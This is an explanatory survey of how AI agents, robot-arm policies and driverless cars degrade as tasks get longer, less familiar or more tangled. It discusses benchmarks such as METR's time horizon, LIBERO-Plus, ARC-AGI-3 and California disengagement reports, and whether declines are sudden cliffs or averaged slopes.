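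However, the levels differ in size. One extension adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task but two or three filtering operations to a database task. A drop at the same level can therefore follow a different number of added steps in each environment. Each level's task set also includes all the tasks from the level below, which makes a cliff look smaller than it is. If half of a set consists of easier tasks that the agent solves 80% of the time, the score can't fall below 40%, even if the agent fails every new task.

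### Agents of late 2026

Newer agents also do worse on longer tasks, but the tests rarely separate length from other sources of difficulty. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks that involve conflicts between agents, sorts its 600 tasks into three bands by the length of their reference solutions.

| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.3% | 26.2% | 13.6% |
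| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.1% | 22.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 26.5% | 21.9% | 3.6% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash's score fell about 5 points from the short to the medium band and 18 from medium to long. That could be the start of a cliff, but three bands are too few to tell. Agents hit the step limit much more often on the longer tasks, so raising it might make the drop smaller.

*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports an even larger drop, but a turn limit makes it harder to interpret. The researchers made tasks harder by adding cross-references and preparatory steps, so that one part depended on another. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed all 15 of the harder tasks and completed all 15 once the researchers removed these links. It averaged 50.0 turns on the harder versions, where the limit was 50, so the limit may have contributed to the failures. The result supports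 Song and Cai's finding that dependency matters, but the test has only two levels of difficulty and can't show what happens between them.

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested agents in mazes with gates, switches and distracting objects. The length of the shortest route accounted for 17% of the variation in their progress, and the number of distractors for only 3%. Agents succeeded in 5 of 39 attempts when the route took 30 actions or fewer, and in none of 66 when it took more than 60. Their average progress fell from 29% to 24%, 14% and 7% across four bands of increasing route length. The decline was gradual, but agents were already failing most attempts where it began, so any cliff would have to lie at shorter routes.

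*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested the strongest agents in this group on programming work. It gave nine models 69 chains of 5 to 15 requests, each with a time budget of two to four hours. One chain asks for an interpreter (a program that runs code) for the Lua language, then for upgrades to four later versions of Lua. The agent always continues from its own code, including any faults it left there.

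Claude Opus 5.5 did best. The share of its runs that had passed every request so far was 54.7% in the first fifth of a chain and 19.2% in the last fifth. Across all nine models, the sharpest drop came between the first and second fifths. A constant failure rate would also produce the steepest drop at the start, so this pattern doesn't by itself show an early cliff. If Opus 5.5 had kept failing at the rate of the first fifth, at most 5% of its runs would have passed every request by the end. The decline was gentler than that, probably because the chains differ in difficulty and runs on the hard ones fail first.

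Reasoning before acting may protect a model from wrong answers in its chat history, but it doesn't remove faults from the code the model builds on. Agents passed 70.2% of requests that followed a success and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Early faults could be spoiling later work, particularly because most checks also retest earlier features. It could equally be that an agent that fails one request in a hard project is likely to fail the next, even with clean code. Zeng and colleagues plan to distinguish between these explanations by starting each request from a correct version of the earlier code.

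## Tests in unfamiliar rather than crowded environments

Testers can count obstacles, disks and steps, but they have no natural unit for novelty. Moving a robot's camera and rewording its instructions both make a task less familiar, but no common scale relates degrees of camera movement to the number of words changed.

Depending on the task, experimenters create novelty by changing a familiar scene, disabling tools, inventing games or rewording questions. Most then compare success with and without the change. This comparison can show that performance drops, but it gives only two data points, which can't show whether the drop is sudden.

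Grading the changes is also difficult. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted altered robot tasks into five difficulty levels by how often four models succeeded at them. Those models are almost certain to do worse at level 5 than at level 1, so a falling curve over these levels is little evidence about the effect of novelty itself.

### Robot arms in altered scenes

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Researchers use it to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see. A model can therefore score above 90% by repeating memorised movements.

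Fei and colleagues changed seven aspects of these tasks, one at a time, and tested ten policies. The table shows success rates for three of the policies and the average drop across all ten.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | Average drop, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 94% | 95% | |
| Camera position | 60% | 16% | 4% | 62 points |
| Robot's starting pose | 37% | 7% | 50% | 60 points |
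| Image noise | 77% | 79% | 25% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 77% | 70% | 34% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 86% | 80% | 59% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 82% | 61% | 72% | 25 points |
| Background | 92% | 79% | 80% | 23 points |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest were large. They turned the camera by as little as 2 degrees, but also moved it up to twice as far from the scene or up to 75 degrees around it. An average over this range can't show whether a policy fails after a slight shift or only after a big one.

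OpenVLA-OFT, which also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, succeeded in 60% of tasks when the outside camera was moved, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 17%. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view doesn't change when the outside camera is moved.

Rewording the instructions had little effect largely because OpenVLA-OFT ignored them. When the researchers left the instruction blank, the policy did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. A flat success curve can therefore mean that a system doesn't use the input the tester is changing.

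*LIBERO-PRO* shows the clearest cliff because it tests a kind of novelty that can be measured, which is distance. Zhou and colleagues moved the target object progressively further from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 collapsed once the object had moved more than 0.2 units on the paper's scale. π0.5, a stronger model with more varied training data, still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4 units, beyond which its success rate also fell to zero.

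The policies kept reaching for the object's training position even when the researchers had removed the object. This could explain why the policies failed so suddenly. Suppose a gripper can pick up anything within 3 centimetres of the point it aims for. A policy that always aims for that position will succeed every time if the object has moved 2 centimetres and fail every time if it has moved 4.

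Changes also do more harm together than their separate effects predict. If one change cuts success to 60% of its normal rate and another cuts it to 80%, independent effects would leave 48%. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, and its success rate was consistently lower than this calculation predicts. Testing one change at a time will therefore overestimate how well such a policy copes with a new building, where the camera, lighting and furniture may all differ.

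Training can remove some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with changed camera positions, but only from 22% to 30% with changed starting poses.

Newer policies have largely solved changed starting poses. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 96.2% of tasks with a changed starting pose, whereas the best of the ten earlier policies succeeded in 50%. Across all seven kinds of change it averaged 87.8%, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. It still has more difficulty with changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene.

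A high score on familiar tasks reveals little about a policy's weaknesses. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy called ABot-M0 succeeded in all 500 attempts at one group of original tasks. It then completed 83% of the altered versions without extra training.

A policy that handles one kind of change well may not handle another. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested a new training method with two different base models. With the first, the policy trained with the new method succeeded at 71 camera-change tasks that the baseline failed, and failed 9 that the baseline completed. With the second, those numbers were 31 and 28, and the clearest gain was on tasks with changed starting poses. Developers therefore have to repeat the whole set of tests after changing the base model.

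### Agents whose tools stop working

A software agent may face an unfamiliar situation when a tool it needs is missing or broken. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave language models 830 database questions and a search tool to find suitable functions among 4,450. Every question had at least two separate solutions. In one condition, the researchers disabled the first solution an agent tried and told the agent that the function was unavailable and that it should try another.

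| Model | All functions working | First solution disabled | Expected if the agent must succeed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is the square of the first success rate, which is the rate we would expect if finding a backup solution were as hard as finding the original one and the two were independent. Most of the measured rates are fairly close to it, so losing a tool seems to affect these agents about as much as doubling the length of the task would. Gemini did noticeably worse than its expected rate.

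The harm also depended on how many functions the agent had to choose from. Disabling one function barely affected Qwen2.5 when the prompt listed only the three relevant to the question, but its success rate fell below 40% when the prompt listed 81. An agent could therefore pass a tool-failure test with a few tools and still struggle with the same failure in a large company's software.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a curve. Agents had to find and combine tools from a library of 1,665 to answer questions about a retail business. The researchers disabled a growing share of the routes to each answer, but always left at least one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of questions with every route open and about 30% with one route left. When the only remaining route was the longest one, it answered 11.4%. That last drop is partly due to the task taking more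 steps.

The way a tool failed also affected accuracy. Some broken tools returned an error message, some did a different job from the one the agent needed, and some returned nonsense, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund. Nonsense values lowered accuracy the most in all four models Liu and colleagues compared. Agents were more likely to pass these values on to other tools, so one silent failure could cause errors in several later steps.

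Agents often got lost even when no tools were disabled. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, it made some progress, took a wrong turn and never made progress again. Across the four models in this analysis, 78% of the wrong turns came after the agent had found a tool that would have helped. Telling agents to keep looking when they were about to give a wrong answer raised the accuracy of most models by less than 5 percentage points. The agents have trouble recognising which tool to use, so more time alone is unlikely to help much.

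### Games that nobody has played before

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced 135 small games played on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. This test sets a minimum difference between games but doesn't rank them by how unfamiliar they are.

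Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the launch in March 2026, scored 0.5%. For each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it completed all its levels the first time they saw it. This doesn't show that a typical person could solve every game.

The score isn't a success rate either. For a completed level, it is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the number a fairly typical successful human needed. A cap limits the credit for beating the human. Later levels also count for more, with the first level of a five-level game contributing one fifteenth of the total. Suppose an AI completes only the first level of every such game, using three times as many actions as the human. It scores $\frac{1}{15} \times \frac{1}{9}$, or 0.7%. Scores below 1% therefore mean that the models got almost nowhere, though they may have finished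 some easy opening levels.

This gap closed within months. The best verified score was still 1.5% on 30 June, according to sethkarten's *Continual Harness*. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

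In the standard setup, the model keeps nothing between turns except the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. This difference affected GPT-6 Astra's performance more than the amount of reasoning it did before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
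| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As in Pai and Xian's digital-fingerprint test, whether the model succeeds can depend on what the software passes back to it.

Comparing scores over time requires the same setup for each model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that many reports compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the standard setup. Astra scored 62.7% on that setup, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

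Better software around the model doesn't always help. In early tests, software that researchers had designed with three of the public games in mind raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it.

It is less clear how much of the progress came from handling novelty better. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that companies had probably trained their models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC benchmarks. As evidence, it notes that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's usual numbering of colours even though the prompt didn't mention it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder. But after several months, developers knew the general format.

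Success in a single game also tends to be all or nothing. ARC Prize observes that once a strong model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. So if a company's agent fails completely in an unfamiliar setting, the next version may handle it well, with few signs of progress in between. A new version could also fail in a setting that the old one handled well, if it misunderstands how that setting works.

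### Close variants of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) makes much smaller changes. The benchmark's 544 questions, which most people find easy, come in families of four closely related versions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions of the questions. Compounding, rather than sensitivity to small changes, could explain most of the drop. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time would give four correct answers in a row 85% to 92% of the time.

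Visual questions accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with questions about text and symbols. Operators can therefore expect less benefit from longer reasoning when an agent has to read signs or count objects.

These results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. They also chose questions where failure would seem absurd. Everyday questions are probably easier for the models, on average.

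### Which small changes cause large drops

Small changes can cause large drops in performance, and how big a change looks to a person doesn't reliably predict the drop. A new background alters most of what a robot sees, yet it reduced performance less than moving the target object a short distance. The robot policies of 2025 did worst when a change broke the link between a remembered scene and a remembered movement. Silent faults harmed software agents more than obvious ones did, because a silent fault gave the agent no reason to change its plan.

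Only the test that moved an object shows a cliff directly, because it varied one measurable distance. To find out whether the other large drops are cliffs, testers would need to try intermediate changes, such as turning a camera by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 degrees. They would also need to repeat the tests with every new model or setup, since both the starting-pose problem and the near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 largely disappeared within about a year.

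## Surveys of many real tasks, and why their smooth averages can hide cliffs

Controlled tests make one task harder at a time. Surveys instead collect many different tasks and measure how success changes with task length, meaning how long a task takes a person rather than how many steps it has. Success declines gradually in these surveys, but an average over many kinds of work can fall gradually even if every kind has a cliff.

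### METR's time horizon

The best-known survey comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the effect of very slow ones.
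2. An AI agent attempts the same task about eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit a curve to the agent's results on all the tasks.

The curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task with human time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The time horizon $h$ is the human time at which success is 50%. On a logarithmic time axis, the curve has an S shape. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If $\beta$ is 1, that implies 80% success on 28-minute tasks and 20% on tasks of a little over seven hours.

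The original 170 tasks ranged from picking a shell script out of four file names, which takes 3 seconds, to software projects that take many hours. Models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. On METR's curve, tasks therefore have to get about 80 to 290 times longer for success to fall from 90% to 10%. With a constant error rate, they would have to get only 22 times longer, so the average decline is very gradual.

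The curve has one visible break, where Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute. The two groups come from different collections, so a change in the kind of task can look like an effect of length.

The human times are also uncertain. In the two collections with longer tasks, only 286 of 558 timed attempts succeeded, and METR uses only the successes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that accounting for the failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' growth rate is more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

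The tasks soon became too easy for the models. METR (2026) introduced a new suite in January, which now has results for 228 tasks. The new horizons mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes the suite as nearly saturated, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. The new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

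Length is only part of what makes these tasks hard. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. So an agent may complete a week-long programming task but fail a shorter task that requires judgement.

### A flat stretch in the curve

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and refits the results of 26 models with a flexible curve. On that curve, difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily again. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

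Someone who tested only tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes would see the success rate stay nearly level and get no warning that it declines beyond 30 minutes, although that decline is not a cliff. Nguyen and Fithian caution that the success rate may have other unusually flat or steep stretches on longer tasks.

Their fit predicted held-out results better than the standard formula did on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are weak by the standards of late 2026. The flat stretch may also reflect which tasks METR happened to choose at those lengths.

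### A much flatter curve from workers' ratings

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a far gentler decline. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks and had 41 language models answer specific examples of these. Experienced workers gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

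Workers accepted 60% of the answers. According to the July 2026 version of the study, making a task ten times longer lowers acceptance by only about 6.6 percentage points from that average. The fitted acceptance rate for the strongest models fell from 67% on tasks of about 6 minutes to 44% on tasks of about 5 days.

Mertens and colleagues studied whether automation arrives suddenly or gradually. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, a slightly better model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a whole band of tasks, whereas if it falls gently, the model improves a little on everything. They measured the slope as the change in the log odds of success for every tenfold increase in task length, and calculated −0.27 for their own data and −1.08 for METR's. A tenfold increase in length would therefore lower a 60% success rate to 53% with their slope and to 34%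 with METR's.

The contrast is probably larger for single models. METR's 80% horizons imply slopes of about −1.8 to −2.3, which would lower success from 60% to between 13% and 20%. The slope of −1.08 may be shallower because it comes from pooling models with very different horizons. But pooling doesn't explain why the workers' ratings are so flat, because Mertens and colleagues also fitted each of their models separately, and few of the curves were much steeper.

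They tested two other explanations for the difference. METR's suite includes tasks that take only a few seconds, but removing the shortest ones only changed its slope to −0.99. Errors in the reported task lengths can flatten a curve, but they would explain the whole difference only if the lengths were typically off by a factor of 5.5.

They favour the explanation that METR's tasks have more clear-cut answers. Subject matter alone can't be the reason, because computing and mathematical tasks in their own survey had a slope of −0.29. A lenient pass mark can't be the reason either. When they counted only answers rated 9 (better than an average worker's), the success rate dropped to 27%, but the slope became even flatter, at −0.21.

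How success is judged may still matter. A test program catches a fault anywhere in the software, but a reader may miss or forgive a wrong figure in a memo. Inconsistent ratings also pull high and low success rates towards the middle. If a fifth of the verdicts were coin tosses, a true fall from 95% to 15% would be measured as a fall from 86% to 22%.

Screening is another possible cause. GPT-4 selected the tasks by estimating whether a language model could save at least 10% of the time they take, which may have removed many tasks that models can't do. Suppose a model can do 80 of 100 short tasks and 40 of 100 long ones, and screening removes half of the tasks it fails in each group. Its success rates become 89% and 57%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. Screening would have to remove a much larger share of the failures to explain the difference from METR.

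The most plausible cause is the format. The prompt contained all the information for the task, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. A person might need five days to gather material for a report, while the model only has to read it and write about a page. Human time would then increase much faster than the number of things the model has to get right. Mertens and colleagues argue that if the word limit hurt long tasks, it would make the curve steeper. That is true of answers that ran out of room, but the limit may also have made the long tasks easier. To find out, researchers would need to have agents do the whole job, including finding and opening the files.

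### How cliffs average out to a slope

Suppose an office agent does ten kinds of job, such as checking invoices or planning trips. For each kind, it always succeeds up to a certain length and always fails beyond it. The limit is 4 minutes for the first kind and doubles for each one after that, reaching 2,048 minutes, or about 34 hours, for the tenth.

A survey that includes every kind of job at every length would find that average success falls by 10 percentage points with each doubling of job length, a gradual decline with no cliff. But if the breaking point for invoices is 32 minutes, a company whose invoices take 30 minutes would see every one succeed, while a company whose invoices take 35 minutes would see every one fail.

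Another agent could have the same average because its success falls by 10 points per doubling on every kind of job. Repeating each job would distinguish the two agents. The table shows how often eight runs of the same job would all have the same result.

| Length of job | Average success | All eight runs agree, with cliffs | All eight runs agree, with gradual declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 90% | 100% | 43% |
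| 24 minutes | 70% | 100% | 6% |
| 1.6 hours | 50% | 100% | 1% |
| 6.4 hours | 30% | 100% | 6% |
| 26 hours | 10% | 100% | 43% |

Real surveys give less information than this imaginary one, because each task has only one length. METR can measure how often a model completes a particular 56-minute data-conversion task, but not how it would do on a version that takes two hours.

### How often repeated runs agree

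Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of METR's sets of repeated runs would either all succeed or all fail if a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans and each run were independent. The actual share was 83%. The expected share is high because the weakest models nearly always fail the long tasks and the strongest nearly always complete the short ones.

For results to agree that often in sets of eight, a model would need a success rate of about 98% or 2% on a given task. So for most combinations of model and task, the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Tasks that take people equally long can be easy or almost impossible for the same model, and averaging over such different tasks can turn many cliffs into a smooth curve.

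Unanimous results don't prove that the cliffs exist, however. A model that can't read a certain file format will fail every time on tasks that use it, whether they take 5 minutes or 5 hours, so those failures have nothing to do with length. Success could also decline gradually with length within each kind of task and still give mostly unanimous results, as long as most tasks in the survey were short or long enough for their kind that the model nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

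Several faults in the data could increase agreement too:

- **Wrong human times.** METR relies on an expert's value for 29% of the tasks, because it could not get valid timings for them. If a task's listed time is far too short or too long, the formula predicts mixed results where the model always fails or always succeeds.
- **Faulty tasks.** A mistake in the scoring program could fail every run, however good the work is.
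- **Linked runs.** Runs that start together may share a technical problem, and a model with little randomness may repeat the same answer.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, compared pairs of runs that started together with pairs that started at different times, and found no clear sign that runs in the same batch agreed more. But the comparison had at most a 13% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.1.

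Results near the limit of a model's ability are also less clear-cut. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR's suite had 19 tasks that would take people more than 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed four of them reliably, ten only some of the time, and five never. The ten mixed results could reflect either a gradual decline or a cliff that is steep but not vertical.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

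Averaging also complicates a debate about what happens within a task. Under Ord's half-life model, which has a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. Zhao quotes him as concluding that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second, perhaps because it has understood the problem by then, so long tasks would be less risky than short tests suggest.

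But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can create the same impression, as Ord had noted in a 2025 footnote. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 4 hours.

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% |
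| 2 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 4 hours | Almost 0% | 50% | 25% |

If the average itself followed a constant hazard rate, it would fall from 45% at 1 hour to 20% at 2 hours, but it falls to only 36%. The hazard rate seems to decline because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy group.

Zhao proved that a time-horizon curve can't settle the question, however many tasks it covers. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it mostly is in METR's data, hazard rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task can all produce the same curve. If it is more than a quarter, the curve rules out constant and falling rates under Zhao's model, but no curve of this type can rule out rising ones.

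Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard rate is constant or rises during a task. If it is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If it rises, the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first, so the two one-hour runs both succeed more often than the two-hour run does.

Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. Many models with horizons of at least 100 minutes showed evidence of a rising hazard rate, but this result depended on which runs and tasks Zhao included.

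| Data included | Models with evidence of a rising rate, older suite | Models with evidence of a rising rate, newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The zero in the last row is a serious weakness because tasks with measured times should be more trustworthy. Zhao lists the mix of tasks and errors in the human times as possible reasons for the difference but could not identify the cause.

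Zhao's median estimates for these models imply that success on a single kind of task falls from 90% to 10% when the task gets about 3 to 5 times longer. On the average curve, the same drop requires tasks at least 80 times longer. If the estimates are right, the average hides much steeper declines on individual kinds of task. Those declines are similar to what happens when an agent's error rate rises in proportion to task length, but they are not instant collapses.

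This estimate assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that the average follows METR's formula. It also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks require harder ideas from the start, the same results would appear without any rise in risk during the task. Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths, with repeats at each.

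### Shorter horizons inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have published estimates of their models' horizons on the companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with a METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That horizon is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

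Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks; METR did not measure it. When he compared each company's figure with the extrapolated horizon for the same model, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. These gaps are still large, and Naam attributes them to real work being messier than benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

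Part of the gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure a task's length. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's own software problems, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times. If OpenAI and Google measure tasks by how long their own staff need, they will report much shorter horizons than METR would for the same work.

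The choice of 80% also matters because the horizon at a high success rate is very short when the average curve is flat. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the strongest models of mid-2024 reached 60% acceptance on tasks of about 1.5 hours. Even by late 2025, the predicted task length for 80% acceptance was no more than about 5 minutes. A company that gives its agents very varied work could see the same pattern.

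An 80% success rate on 12-minute jobs could come from an agent that fails one run in five on every job, or from one that always fails on a fifth of the jobs and never on the rest. In the first case, the company can check the output and rerun the failures. In the second, rerunning a failed job won't help, and the company needs to find out which jobs not to give the agent.

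## Records of driverless cars on public roads

On public roads, driverless cars face traffic that no one set up as a test. Since 2014, California has required companies to record their cars' failures on these roads. The records show how often a test car needed a human driver, but not how difficult the street was to drive at the time.

### What counts as a disengagement

A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode because of a failure or for safety. Under the definition in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, which applied until 2026, companies had to count one whenever the system detected a failure in itself or safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For a car with nobody at the wheel, they had to count any occasion when safety required switching the system off.

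Each company sent the state a yearly report running from December to November. For every event, the report listed the type of road, who or what ended autonomous mode, and a plain description of the cause, including weather and traffic. It also listed how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

In practice, companies decide what to count as a disengagement, as The Robot Report notes. If a driver takes over because the car seems to be braking late, someone at the company has to judge whether safety required it. The Brad Ideas article *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* calls disengagements "a messy statistic" because teams report different things.

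In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new regulations, California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's own wording is narrower. A company that followed the department's description would report very different numbers from one that followed the wording, even for the same driving.

The share of events that drivers initiated also varies widely. In Google's first report, which Automotive Fleet summarised, the software detected a failure in 272 cases and the driver stepped in in 69 others, or 20% of the total. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites a later study in which humans initiated 25%. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) cites another, on data up to 2020, in which they initiated 80%, often because they felt uncomfortable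 or didn't trust the car. These studies used different samples, but a count that depends this much on drivers' comfort and trust is a poor measure of what the car can do.

The reports also leave out most driverless travel. They exclude simulation, private roads, other states and any service that runs under a deployment permit, which a company needs to operate commercially. By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven about 150 million miles without a human driver in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, but its latest disengagement report covers 3.3 million miles.

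### Rates from 2016 to 2025

The next table shows how many miles three companies drove per disengagement. The 2017 and 2018 figures come from The Robot Report (2019), the 2020 figures from The Robot Report (2021), and the 2025 figures from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group that campaigns against the rapid release of driverless cars, but it took its counts from the state's data.

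| Company | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 5,596 | 11,017 | 29,945 | 19,234 |
| Cruise | 1,254 | 5,205 | 28,520 | |
| Zoox | | 1,923 | 1,627 | 60,682 |

Early improvement was very fast. General Motors' Cruise cut its rate from about 18 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2016 to 0.8 in 2017, according to Claims Journal (2018). Mercedes-Benz reported 824 disengagements in about 1,088 miles in 2017, or one every 1.3 miles.

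Progress has been uneven since then. Waymo's disengagement rate rose from 0.033 per 1,000 miles in 2020 to 0.126 in 2021, an increase the company attributed to a new vehicle, according to a Verge article reproduced on techyes. The rate was still higher in 2025 than in 2020, but Waymo had only 21 disengagements in 2020, so the difference could be due to chance.

Nuro, which is developing robotaxis with Uber, had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, so its rate per mile tripled. Consumer Watchdog takes this as evidence that Nuro's technology isn't ready, but Nuro may also have moved to harder streets, changed its software or told its drivers to step in sooner. The tripling could be a cliff if the streets became only slightly busier, or an ordinary decline if they became much busier, and the reports don't show how much busier they became.

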